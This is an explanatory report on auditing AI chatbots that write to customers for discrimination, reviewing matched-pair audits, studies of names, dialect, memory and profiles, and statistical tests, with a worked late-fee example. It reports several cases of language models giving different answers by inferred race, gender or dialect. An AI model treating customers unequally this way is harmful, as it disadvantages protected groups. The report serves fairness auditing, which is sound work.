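# Detecting discrimination in AI-written messages to customers

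## What it means for an AI system to write differently to different customers

Many companies use language models, programs that generate text in response to text, to answer customers' complaints, explain products, make offers, and try to persuade people to stay or to pay. A customer message (free text that an AI system writes to a customer on a company's behalf) usually depends on more than the customer's question. The model's input may also include a name, a stored profile or earlier conversations, and the customer's phrasing may reflect a dialect. Any of these can be an identity cue, a hint about the customer's race, sex, age or other group. Discrimination becomes a concern when the cue changes the message and nothing in the request justifies the change.

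### A late fee and two names

Suppose a borrower asks a lender's chatbot to waive a $30 late fee. She explains that her payment arrived four days late because her employer paid her late, and that she has never missed a due date before. An auditor sends this request twice, signed once as Emily Walsh and once as Lakisha Washington. Everything else is the same, including the account history that the chatbot can look up. The two replies could differ in tone, in the help they give, in the concession and in persuasive pressure. A concession is something of value that the lender grants, here the waiver. Persuasive pressure is how strongly a message pushes the reader toward an action, whether or not she takes it.

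| What may change | Reply to Emily Walsh | Reply to Lakisha Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Greets her by name and thanks her for explaining | Opens with the date on which the account became past due |
| Help given | Explains how to move the due date to after payday | Links to a general help page |
| Concession | Waives the $30 | Declines |
| Persuasive pressure | Mentions that automatic payment exists | Urges her to enroll today and warns her twice about her credit record |

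These differences can occur separately. The chatbot could refuse Washington warmly, or waive her fee in one curt sentence. The concession is the easiest to put a dollar value on, but the help may be worth more over a year if only one of the two borrowers learns that she can move her due date. The better reply is also not always obvious. Three paragraphs on how late fees work could be generous or condescending, depending on what the borrower already knew.

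### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. The law forbids certain differences in treatment based on protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex or age. If the chatbot regularly waives the fee for Walsh but not for Washington, and nothing else changed, the name must be the cause, and the name stands in for race. What a court would need to know about the lender's intentions is a separate question.

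If the lender instead tells the chatbot to waive late fees only for borrowers who use automatic payment, and the chatbot ignores names, Walsh and Washington will get identical replies because their accounts are identical. But if 60% of the lender's white borrowers use automatic payment and only 40% of its Black borrowers do, Black borrowers who pay late will get fewer waivers. Unless the lender can justify the rule, perhaps by showing that people on automatic payment rarely pay late twice, this is disparate impact, which is an unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. A test that changes only the name would miss this harm because it keeps the payment method the same.

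### Why free text is harder to audit than a decision

Someone who audits loan approvals has a single outcome to measure and can compare approval rates across groups. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out that common measures of this kind apply only where a system makes a classification decision. They distinguish fairness toward the person in the conversation, which they call first-person fairness, from fairness toward people whom a system ranks or screens. The late-fee request involves both, because the borrower is the one chatting and the reply contains a decision about her money. An auditor who recorded only that decision would learn nothing about the other three rows of the table.

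Chatbots also give different replies to the same prompt. Eloundou and colleagues discuss a prompt containing the abbreviation "ECE", which ChatGPT answered sometimes with education projects and sometimes with engineering projects. The mix shifted with the user's name, so no single reply could reveal the pattern. In the late-fee example, if the lender's chatbot grants 60% of waiver requests whatever the name, a single pair of requests still has a 48% chance of producing two different answers, and half of those mismatches will favor Washington. A screenshot of one such pair is therefore very weak evidence of discrimination, and the auditor has to send the pair many times and compare the two sets of replies.

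The wording of the request matters too. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in the ECE prompt, the difference between the two names disappeared. An auditor who tries only one phrasing of the late-fee request may therefore miss a difference that another phrasing would produce, or find one that goes away when the request is reworded.

In a conversation, an auditor can replay the customer's first message under a new name, but not the whole exchange, because a customer who gets a different first reply may write something different next. Testing only first replies could miss differences in how the chatbot handles fee waivers. A borrower who hears "no" may push back, and the chatbot may give in to one borrower sooner than to another.

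### Matched-pair audits

The test with Walsh and Washington is a matched-pair audit, in which the auditor sends the same request with only the identity cue changed and compares the replies. According to HUD, the US housing department, fair housing groups have used this method with pairs of testers to investigate reported discrimination since the 1960s. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) describes a British study, published in 1968, in which a researcher named Daniel used matched actors to test for racial discrimination in housing and jobs. Critics objected that a tester who expects discrimination may unintentionally help to produce it.

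Written applications avoid that problem. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke introduced them in England in 1969, and the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests* lists some of the names they used: John or Mary Robinson for the Anglo-Saxon applicants, Errol or Eva Gardiner for the West Indian ones. Letters let a researcher control every word and publish the text for others to check. An employer would have noticed two identical letters, so researchers wrote each pair in different styles and swapped the styles between the groups to even out any effect. This constraint doesn't apply to a chatbot whose sessions share no memory, so an auditor can send it exactly the same words thousands of times.

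In the best-known study in this tradition, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago, including some for customer service jobs. They took distinctively white and Black names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people did not read that way. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a difference of about 50%. They estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as eight extra years of experience would.

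The pattern is much less striking in individual ads. Employers treated the two groups alike in 88% of cases, mostly because they called nobody. Of the 220 ads that produced any callback, 111 favored the white names, 46 favored the Black names and 63 favored neither. Someone who saw only a few of those 46 would have concluded that employers preferred Black applicants. The evidence of discrimination is that more than twice as many ads favored the white names as the Black names, and an auditor of a chatbot whose replies vary has to look for the same kind of imbalance.

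Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of the résumés. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. So the size of a gap can depend on the other information about a person. Anyone who audits the lender's chatbot should vary the borrower's payment record as well as her name, in case a clean record makes the chatbot's messages more lenient for Walsh than for Washington.

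Names are an imperfect cue for race. Some employers may not have noticed them, and people with racially distinctive names are not representative of their group. A name may also suggest social class, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that class explained their result. A callback is only the first step toward a job, just as a friendly greeting doesn't mean a customer will get a fee waived.

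### How human staff treat the same request

Human staff don't treat all customers equally either, so their record is the natural comparison for a chatbot that replaces them. Much of the evidence comes from libraries, which answer reference questions by email. Shachaf and Horowitz (2006), in *Are virtual reference services color blind?*, found that US librarians gave African American and Arab users poorer service than white, Hispanic, Asian and Jewish users, when only the users' names differed. "Ahmed Ibrahim" waited an average of three and a half days for a reply, while "Moshe Cohen" waited less than one. But the study covered only 138 emails to 23 libraries. Furlan (2007), in *Virtual Racism Rears its Head*, a review of the study, objected that a few very slow replies could have skewed the averages and that the researchers had not checked what the names conveyed.

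Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz (2008) did not replicate the finding in a larger study, *Service equality in virtual reference*. They analyzed 676 emails to 142 libraries and found no significant differences between groups in speed, reliability or courtesy. They acknowledged that their design might explain this, since the heads of the libraries had agreed to take part and staff may have been on their guard. However, librarians used the first name of "Chang Su" less often than anyone else's, possibly because they could not tell which of the two names it was. A harmless habit like greeting people by their first name can therefore lead to different treatment of one group without any ill will.

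Hamer (2021) adapted the original design for England, with 144 emails to 24 university libraries. *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision* (Goldstein, 2022) reports that the Black African persona, "Ebunoluwa Nweke", was the least likely to get a reply. "Zhao Jinghua" got the best service overall, even though librarians were the least likely to use her given name. Goldstein called the claim of ethnic bias premature, with reason. Each persona sent only 24 emails, and Hamer scored the replies on 27 characteristics, so some differences would have appeared by chance. *Gender and racial bias in email reference services* (Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu, 2023) used a much larger sample of 1,960 emails to 505 US libraries and found largely equitable service, with occasional favor toward the white woman and, in academic libraries, toward the Black man.

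*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) found a racial gap in how often libraries answered emails. The study sent simple questions, such as when the office was open, to 19,079 local public offices in the United States. The offices answered 71.66% of the emails with white-sounding names and 67.96% of those with Black-sounding names. Among the 4,894 libraries in the sample, the gap was about four percentage points. The public-library part of the 2008 follow-up had little chance of detecting a gap that small, because it had only 176 emails per race and a margin of error of roughly nine points. Even 1,960 emails would be barely enough to detect it.

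Giulietti and colleagues also measured tone. They counted a reply as cordial if it addressed the sender by name or contained a greeting or thanks, such as "Dear", "Hello" or "Thank". Of the replies to white-sounding names, 73.52% were cordial, against 67.9% of the replies to Black-sounding names. This gap is wider than the gap in response rates, and they found no difference in the length or speed of the replies. A keyword search is a crude way to measure courtesy, but an auditor who measured only length and speed would have missed this difference.

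Feldberg and Kim emailed about 6,000 US hotels from 12 invented accounts and asked for restaurant recommendations. Employees were significantly more likely to answer people with white-sounding names, according to the part of their New York Times essay quoted in Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*. The answers also varied enormously, they write in Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service*. Some employees sent a link to Google, and a few recommended dozens of restaurants with personal notes on the pastry. Feldberg and Kim argue that researchers have too often treated discrimination as a yes-or-no question, which leaves out most of what a customer experiences.

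The study nearest to the late-fee example concerns complaints to airlines. For *Racial Bias in Customer Service*, Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann collected more than 57,000 complaints that customers had posted on Twitter. The complaints went to seven major US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015, according to Mantica's *Racial discrimination of airline customers on Twitter*. The researchers used facial recognition software to infer each customer's race from the profile picture and recorded whether the airline replied. Airlines replied to 49.5% of white customers, 50.07% of Asian customers and 44.78% of Black customers (Rui 2024, *Racial bias in customer service*). The raw reply rate for Black customers was therefore a little under 10% lower, in relative terms, than the rate for white customers. Mantica reports a gap of 12% when Black customers are compared with similar white customers.

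Nobody sent the same complaint twice, as a matched-pair audit would, so Black customers may have complained about different things, or in a different style, in ways that the statistical controls did not capture. The researchers make a good case against this explanation. The gap was absent where profile pictures did not reveal the customer's race, and a gap caused by the complaints themselves should have remained. They advise airlines to hide profile pictures from the staff who answer. A lender could likewise remove the borrower's name before her request reaches the model, though her phrasing and account history might still hint at her race.

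Much of this evidence is about people who never got a reply, which rarely happens with a chatbot. The lender's chatbot will answer both Walsh and Washington, so any difference has to be in the replies themselves. There is less evidence on how human replies differ, and it covers greetings, completeness and speed, but not refunds, waivers or pressure to pay. Models also may not repeat the human pattern. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, had three small open models answer library emails and detected no difference by race.

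## How names, dialect and stored history change a reply

A language model generates each reply from one block of text, which the company's software assembles. In the late-fee example, that text would contain the lender's standing instructions (the system prompt), the borrower's account record, perhaps some of her earlier chats, and her new message.

Identity cues enter this text through four channels. A name usually comes from an account field or a saved memory, so the customer doesn't have to type it. Dialect comes from the request itself. Earlier conversations add the customer's past topics and writing style. A profile entry may state her group outright, for example "female, 67". According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a chatbot saves information either when the user asks or unprompted, so a customer may have a profile entry she never requested.

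### Inferring a group or reacting to the words

A cue can change a reply in two ways. The model may infer a group from the cue and respond to the group, for example by treating "Lakisha" as a sign that the borrower is Black and then writing more sternly. Or it may respond to the words themselves, without inferring who wrote them. Changing "5" to "some" altered ChatGPT's answers to the ECE prompt, so a request in dialect, which changes far more words, could also alter a reply through its wording alone.

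Whether the model reacts only to wording affects who gets the worse reply and what would fix it. If it does, white and Black borrowers who write in AAVE (African American Vernacular English) will get the same reply, and removing names from the input will change nothing. Black customers will still bear most of the harm, because more of them write in AAVE.

### Whether different cues for one group have the same effect

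Most audits use a single cue, usually a name, to draw conclusions about a whole group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether one cue is enough to support such conclusions. They started with 501 questions asking for advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment the user describes is illegal. They expanded these to 14,440 questions by varying details such as the symptom, job and city. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender.

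The researchers then added cues to each question. Some prompts included a line of stored memory giving the user's first name, race or gender. Others began with a real earlier conversation with a Black or white American. A third set translated the question into AAVE, so "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". This produced 14.8 million prompts for three models: GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. Nearly all of them include names or earlier conversations, because each question appeared with 600 names and 400 conversations, while only 14,440 are in AAVE.

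The models had to answer with "Yes", "No" or a single dollar amount, so the results are evidence about decisions, such as whether to waive a fee, but not about the tone or helpfulness of the message around them.

To compare two cues, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each one shifted the answer to each question. If a model answers "Yes" to a question 60% of the time with no cue and 70% of the time with a Black-sounding name, the shift for that question is ten percentage points. Repeating this for every question gives a list of shifts for the cue. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two cues' lists, which is 1 if the shifts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Finally, they averaged the correlations across the models using the Fisher z transformation, a standard adjustment.

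| Cues compared, for the same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other types of cue | 0.7 |
| AAVE and other types of cue | 0.49 |

An auditor who tests names will learn a good deal about explicit labels and much less about dialect. But the 0.99 correlation doesn't mean that names reliably reveal how a model treats Black users, because the shifts produced by Black-sounding and white-sounding names also correlated at about 0.99 with each other. Most of a name's effect on an answer was the same whichever race the name suggested.

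The figure for dialect is probably somewhat too low. Each shift for a name averages the answers over 100 names per race, but each question had only one AAVE version, so random variation between runs weakens the correlation for dialect more. However, all the lists subtract the same no-cue answers, and random variation in those answers raises the correlations by making the lists look more alike.

The average gaps between Black and white users, which don't depend on these correlations, also changed with the cue. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced gaps near zero, but dialect and explicit labels often produced larger ones. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. An audit that used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6%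 for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right. If a company's customers write in dialect and the model never receives their names, the dialect result is the one that matters, even if every other cue gives a different result. The gaps were modest, at most about 8% in relative terms.

### What the models could infer

Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-3.1 guessed correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was written in AAVE, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" 9.7% of the time and LLaMA-3.1 14.5%. When the models were given earlier conversations by Black users, they guessed "Black" less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 35.6% of prompts with names such as Tyquan and Laquanda, but for only 8.6% of prompts with names from a list that includes Jerome and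 Maurice, the two names that Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped from their résumés.

When the models did guess a user's race, the guess often predicted the answer better than the cue did. Across versions of the same question, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white. The race that the cue was meant to convey was associated with a difference of only $238. Inferred race predicted the answers in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and reading level, a rough measure of how complex the prompt's language is, did so in all nine. Both inferred race and the prompt's language therefore seem to affect the answers, but these are correlations, and a name that leads a model to guess "Black" may also suggest a social class or an age.

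OLMo-2 shows most clearly that a model can react to wording. It never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in AAVE, and in the other two tasks it answered "Yes" 4% and 8% more often. So asking a model whether it can tell a customer's race is a poor way to rule out unequal treatment.

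OLMo-2 may still have represented race internally. It also failed to answer "Black" in about a third of the prompts that stated the user's race, so its guesses don't reliably show what it can detect. A native speaker checked all 546 phrases translated into AAVE and corrected two, but a literal translation may not resemble what a customer would type to a lender. The comparison text was standard English, which differs from AAVE in formality as well as in any association with race, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race.

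Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied a similar question for gender, using free text, in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct. The four models they tested generally wrote plainer text in response to the first style, and GPT-4 wrote less formal text. The replies did not differ in politeness, although the requests differed greatly.

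Van Koevering and Field then added a man's or a woman's name for the model to use as a sign-off, which made virtually no difference. To test whether a model registers such a name, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, where chance is 50%. A model may therefore encode a customer's likely gender without acting on it. This evidence is indirect, since the probes used a small Llama model while the test of names ran on GPT-4. It also doesn't show whether the models treated the request's wording as a sign of gender or just reacted to the wording itself. The model was also drafting documents for the user to send, whereas a company's chatbot writes to the user.

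### Earlier conversations

A stored conversation can affect later advice even if it doesn't mention the customer's demographic group. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salary, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of more than 34,000 real conversations whose users had reported their age, gender and other traits. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But recommendations following two individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

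The topic of the conversation explained more of this variation than the user's group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgeting or looking for work. The models were also bad at inferring users' characteristics from their conversations. Kimi K2.6, the strongest model tested, did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency.

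The topics users discuss can lead a model to treat groups differently. Younger users, for example, talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. This would be expected if the models were reacting to topics, which the instruction doesn't mention.

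A borrower who asked the lender last month about budgeting after a layoff might therefore get a different answer about her late fee than one who asked about a travel card. Some of that difference could be justified, since hardship is a reason to waive a fee. The effect may differ in size at the lender. Neplenbroek and colleagues attached questions to unrelated conversations and required answers of one word or one number, while a lender's stored chats would cover fewer subjects, mostly related to money.

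### Profiles and long-term memory

A profile entry states the user's group or circumstances, so the model doesn't have to infer them. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a stored user profile and then asked multiple-choice questions about how people in short scenarios would feel. The profile was irrelevant to the right answer. They wrote each profile in two versions, one with wealth and good connections and one with financial and social obstacles.

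Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% with an advantaged profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. Most of the drop came from having a profile at all, so an auditor who compared only the two profiles would find a gap of less than three points and miss the drop of more than ten points that affects both users. Misjudging how a person feels could plausibly lead to a worse reply to a complaint, but Fang and colleagues did not test replies to complaints.

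Some systems also have long-term memory. The software saves each exchange, searches the saved exchanges when a new question arrives, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges with this kind of system, using six models and three memory designs. They rewrote some of the user's questions to include a prejudiced aside, such as blaming a setback on a particular group. After every 20 exchanges, they had the model score attributes such as expected salary or trustworthiness for people who differed in only one trait.

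Score differences grew as the exchanges accumulated, and prejudice about one trait spread to decisions about others. A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little and for a while. Attaching a fairness tag to each exchange before saving it reduced the build-up by more than half.

The bias in this experiment came from what the user wrote about other people, not from the user's own identity. The danger for a company is greatest if many customers share a single memory, or if staff notes feed into it, because one person's remarks could then affect the reply to the next customer. An auditor who tests only new accounts would miss this because their memory is empty.

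### Stated and unstated identity

Explicit labels are convenient for an audit because their meaning is clear, but they can exaggerate the effect on ordinary customers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of cue across seven models, looking for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. Names in the system prompt produced a difference in one combination, real earlier conversations in nine, and explicit statements in the user's own message in 20.

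Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take such a statement as a request for a personalized answer. Few borrowers would mention their race when asking about a late fee, so a lender would learn little about its actual customers from a test built on such statements. Most of the tasks again required a short answer. Differences were rare in the only free-text task, writing about political issues.

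Labels can also make a model look fairer than it is. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 moral dilemmas about a person. One version of the prompt stated the person's gender and race, while another made the model work them out by solving a logic puzzle. Hiding the label made the models 4.4 percentage points more likely to switch to an option that harmed the person, but only 0.9 points more likely to switch in the person's favor. The change remained when Shafiei and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model had solved the puzzle correctly.

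They argue that models behave better when a prompt resembles a fairness test. That may be true, but decisions became less favorable on average for every group, including men and white people, and three models moved in the opposite direction. The result is better evidence that models become harsher when identity is hidden than that they discriminate more between groups. The dilemmas also concern a third person rather than the user, and a puzzle forces the model to identify the group. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, names and earlier conversations rarely led models to do so.

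### Choosing names for an audit

Most companies hold their customers' names, so names are an obvious cue to test. Testers usually choose names using public records and surveys. Weeber and colleagues used North Carolina voter registrations and assigned a name to a group if at least 90% of the voters with that name belonged to the group. Voter records, like the birth records that Bertrand and Mullainathan used, don't show what a reader or a model infers from a name.

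Names can suggest nationality, religion and age as well as race and social class. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used count Stavros, Shlomo and Aoife as white names, and Mamadou and Fatou as Black ones, so a gap in results between two such lists could partly reflect nationality or religion. Mamie and Hattie may suggest an older woman. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a set of test questions for bias, avoids names partly because their meaning varies from place to place. For example, Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer signals a Hindu identity in some communities and a Muslim one in others.

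In *FairFund-Bench*, a test of how models distribute aid money, Lukk (2026) tried to remove one of these associations by choosing names with similar perceived competence. He started with 533 full names that survey respondents had rated, 124 of which had complete ratings. He kept the 84 names that respondents clearly associated with one race and whose surname alone suggested the same race. Within each combination of race and gender, he then chose the five names whose ratings for competence and hard work were closest to the overall average. The final 40 include Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. Average competence ratings for the four racial groups ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33 on a five-point scale.

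If a gap appears between these names, perceived competence is unlikely to explain it. But matching may hide some of the discrimination an auditor is looking for. Suppose people rate many Black-sounding names as less competent because of a racial stereotype, and a model has learned the same stereotype. An audit that uses only the Black-sounding names people don't rate this way will understate how badly the model treats customers with the others. Running the audit with both matched and unmatched names would show how much matching changes the result. Lukk did not match names on class or foreignness, and his ratings came from people, whose associations may differ from a model's.

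### Deciding which cues to test

An auditor should begin by getting the complete input that the company's model receives for a sample of real requests, including saved memories and anything the software retrieves from the account. The customer's screen won't show this.

| What the model receives | What to vary | Useful extra comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A name from the account | Several names per group, in the same field | The same request with no name |
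| The customer's own wording | AAVE and standard English versions, which speakers of the dialect have checked | Informal standard English at a similar reading level |
| Earlier conversations | Real histories from customers in different groups | Histories on the same topic |
| A profile entry | The value of the entry, such as the customer's age | The same request with no profile |

The extra comparisons help separate the effect of a group from the effect of adding a name, a profile or some informal language. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue, along with the range across cues, instead of one pooled figure. For example, if a chatbot ignores names but grants fewer waivers to people who write in AAVE, averaging the two results will make the gap look half as large as it is for those customers.

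Real customers also present several cues at once. The late-fee auditor could send four versions of the request, pairing each of the two names with a standard English message and an AAVE one. If the AAVE versions get fewer waivers under both names, hiding the borrower's name from the model won't close that gap.

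## Testing whether replies differ between groups at all

Before choosing a feature to measure, such as tone or waivers, an auditor should check whether the replies to two groups differ at all.

This check begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the auditor tries to disprove. Here the assumption is that the chatbot's replies to a given request have the same distribution whichever identity cue is present. In the late-fee example, once the auditor has replaced the borrower's name in each reply with a placeholder, this means that for every possible reply *y*:

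P(*y* | request from Emily Walsh) = P(*y* | request from Lakisha Washington)

The condition is strict enough that a chatbot would violate it by explaining its refusals only to Walsh, even if it waived the fee equally often for both women and its messages to them were of equal length.

If the null hypothesis is true, the name attached to each reply is arbitrary, so shuffling the names among the replies should make no difference. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this idea to compare whole texts. They collect the same number of replies to an original prompt and to a changed version of it, and convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how similar the original prompt's replies are to each other and to the changed prompt's replies. If the change had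 no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike.

To test whether the gap between the two groups' replies is larger than chance would produce, researchers shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the gap each time. If 19 of 999 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. As they expected, the test detected a change for a comedian but none for a doctor or a nurse. It also detected none for a child or a robot from the future, so either those roles barely changed the answers or the test was not sensitive enough. They note that a negative result rules out only differences that the similarity score can capture. For example, an embedding may place "We can waive the fee" and "we can't waive the fee" close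 together because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

### Training a classifier to guess the group

A diagnostic classifier is a model trained to guess the customer's group from the reply alone. The auditor collects replies to many requests under both sets of names and replaces the names and other trivial giveaways, such as "Mr." or an email address, so that the classifier can't succeed just by finding "Lakisha" in the greeting. She then trains the classifier on some of the replies, each labeled with the correct group, and has it guess the group for the rest. If its guesses are better than chance, the two groups' replies differ.

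Removing too much from the replies can hide a real difference. "Hi Emily" is friendlier than "Dear Ms. Washington", so the auditor should use one placeholder for first names and another for a title with a surname. The held-out replies should also be to customers whose names don't appear in the training set. Otherwise, the classifier may learn quirks of the replies to one particular name.

Suppose the auditor holds out 1,000 replies, 500 from each group, and the classifier guesses 530 correctly. Random guessing would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8, so the result is z = (530 − 500)/15.8 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce 530 or more correct guesses about 3% of the time, but 1.9 is just below 1.96, the usual threshold for a test that counts deviations in both directions. The auditor should collect more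 replies, because if the classifier kept the same accuracy on 4,000, z would be 3.8.

This formula assumes that the guesses are independent, which they may not be if many replies answer the same few requests. A safer method is to shuffle the group labels within each request, retrain the classifier, record how many guesses it gets right, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The auditor can then count how often a classifier trained on shuffled labels gets 530 or more right.

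Even an accuracy of 53% could reflect a difference that customers would care about. Suppose the chatbot waives the fee for 60% of customers with white-sounding names and 54% of those with Black-sounding names, and its replies are otherwise alike. The best strategy is to guess "white" whenever the chatbot waives the fee and "Black" otherwise. This is right for 60% of the first group and 46% of the second, an average of 53%.

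### The library audits

Wang and colleagues used this method in their 2026 library audit. They wrote emails from patrons in 12 groups, combining two sexes with six racial or ethnic categories. Three small open models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B, answered as librarians. Some emails asked a university library questions such as where a team's name came from, and others asked a public library for help with tasks such as uploading a résumé. Each model wrote 2,500 replies in each setting. The researchers then tested whether three classifiers of different designs could predict the patron's sex or race from the 50 most common content words in the replies.

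None of the 18 tests for race reached statistical significance. For sex, two of the three classifiers beat chance on Llama's replies to the university emails, with accuracies of 53.6% and 55.8%. The difference was in the salutation. Llama used "Dear" in 66.1% of its replies to women's names and 48.4% of its replies to men's, and no other word passed the researchers' thresholds. The difference did not appear in the public-library replies.

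The salutation also shows that the classifiers were not very sensitive. Guessing "woman" whenever a reply contained "Dear" would have been right about 59% of the time, which is better than any of the three classifiers, one of which did not detect the signal at all.

The result for race is less certain than the researchers' summary suggests. They tested significance using only five accuracy figures per classifier, one for each run of the experiment, so a classifier typically had to beat chance by about four percentage points to count as significant. On Ministral's public-library replies, one classifier guessed race correctly 19.8% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. Using the same method as the worked example, that is 494 correct guesses out of 2,500, compared with about 417 expected by chance (z ≈ 4.1). Luck would rarely produce such a result even across all 36 tests in the audit. This calculation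 again treats the guesses as independent, so it doesn't establish that Ministral responded to race, but it does justify rerunning the test with shuffled labels.

The names were also a weak cue for race. Wang and colleagues chose first names without regard to race, so only the surname could suggest it. A patron in either the Black or the white group could be called Jennifer Smith. A model could therefore have passed this audit even if it treated Lakisha Washington worse than Emily Walsh.

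An earlier audit is evidence that the method can detect differences when a cue has a large effect. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the same three models and three commercial ones on university emails. Each email ended with a line stating the patron's role, such as "Undergraduate student". For all six models, at least two of the three classifiers predicted the role significantly better than chance. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best classifier was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. But a stated role is a much stronger cue than a surname, and it may justify a different reply, so this result doesn't show that the classifiers would detect a subtle difference by race.

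The 2025 audit did find one small signal for race. One classifier guessed race correctly from Llama's replies 18.6% of the time. The 2026 audit did not find that signal. The average reply lengths for the three shared models are identical in the two audits, which suggests the researchers analyzed the same replies again. If so, the result probably changed because of choices in the analysis, such as cutting Llama's word list from 120 words to 50. An auditor should settle such choices before looking at the results.

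### What a null result leaves open

Showing that replies do not differ between groups requires an equivalence test, because a test can fail to detect a difference that exists. Even a very sensitive classifier can only find differences in the features it receives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that replies with indistinguishable wording may still differ in accuracy, depth or the quality of the sources they recommend. If a lender's chatbot gave one group the wrong due date more often, a count of common words would not reveal it.

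A lender that copied the library settings could miss whether a reply grants or refuses a request. Those settings, like those of many text classifiers, ignored very common words such as "the" and "of", and standard lists of such words usually include "not". Without that word, the classifier would treat "we will waive the fee" and "we will not waive the fee" as identical. The lender should keep common words in the analysis and record the decision separately.

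The library emails also asked only for information. The models had no fee to waive and no reason to press anyone to pay, so the audits provide little evidence about concessions or persuasive pressure. When a classifier does find a difference, someone still has to decide whether it matters, because it may be one that few customers would object to, such as the use of "Dear".

### Using an LLM judge as a research assistant

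Word counts capture little of a reply's meaning. An LLM judge can compare two replies directly and describe how they differ. A 2024 study of ChatGPT by Eloundou and colleagues was the first to do this on a large scale with real conversations. The models it tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, are now out of date, but OpenAI still lists a first-person fairness evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card, its report on how it tested the model.

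The researchers took the first messages of 1.1 million real conversations and had the models answer them again as if the users had different names. They put the name either in ChatGPT's stored memory or in a profile like those users can write about themselves. GPT-4o then judged the replies in three ways.

The study first scored each reply from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, and tone and politeness. In 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o mini, average scores differed by less than 0.1% between women's and men's names and by at most 0.15% between races. Neither difference was statistically significant. Of the three measures, this one is the most relevant to customer messages, but an average over random chats can hide a gap in one kind of request. The study's human raters did not check these scores.

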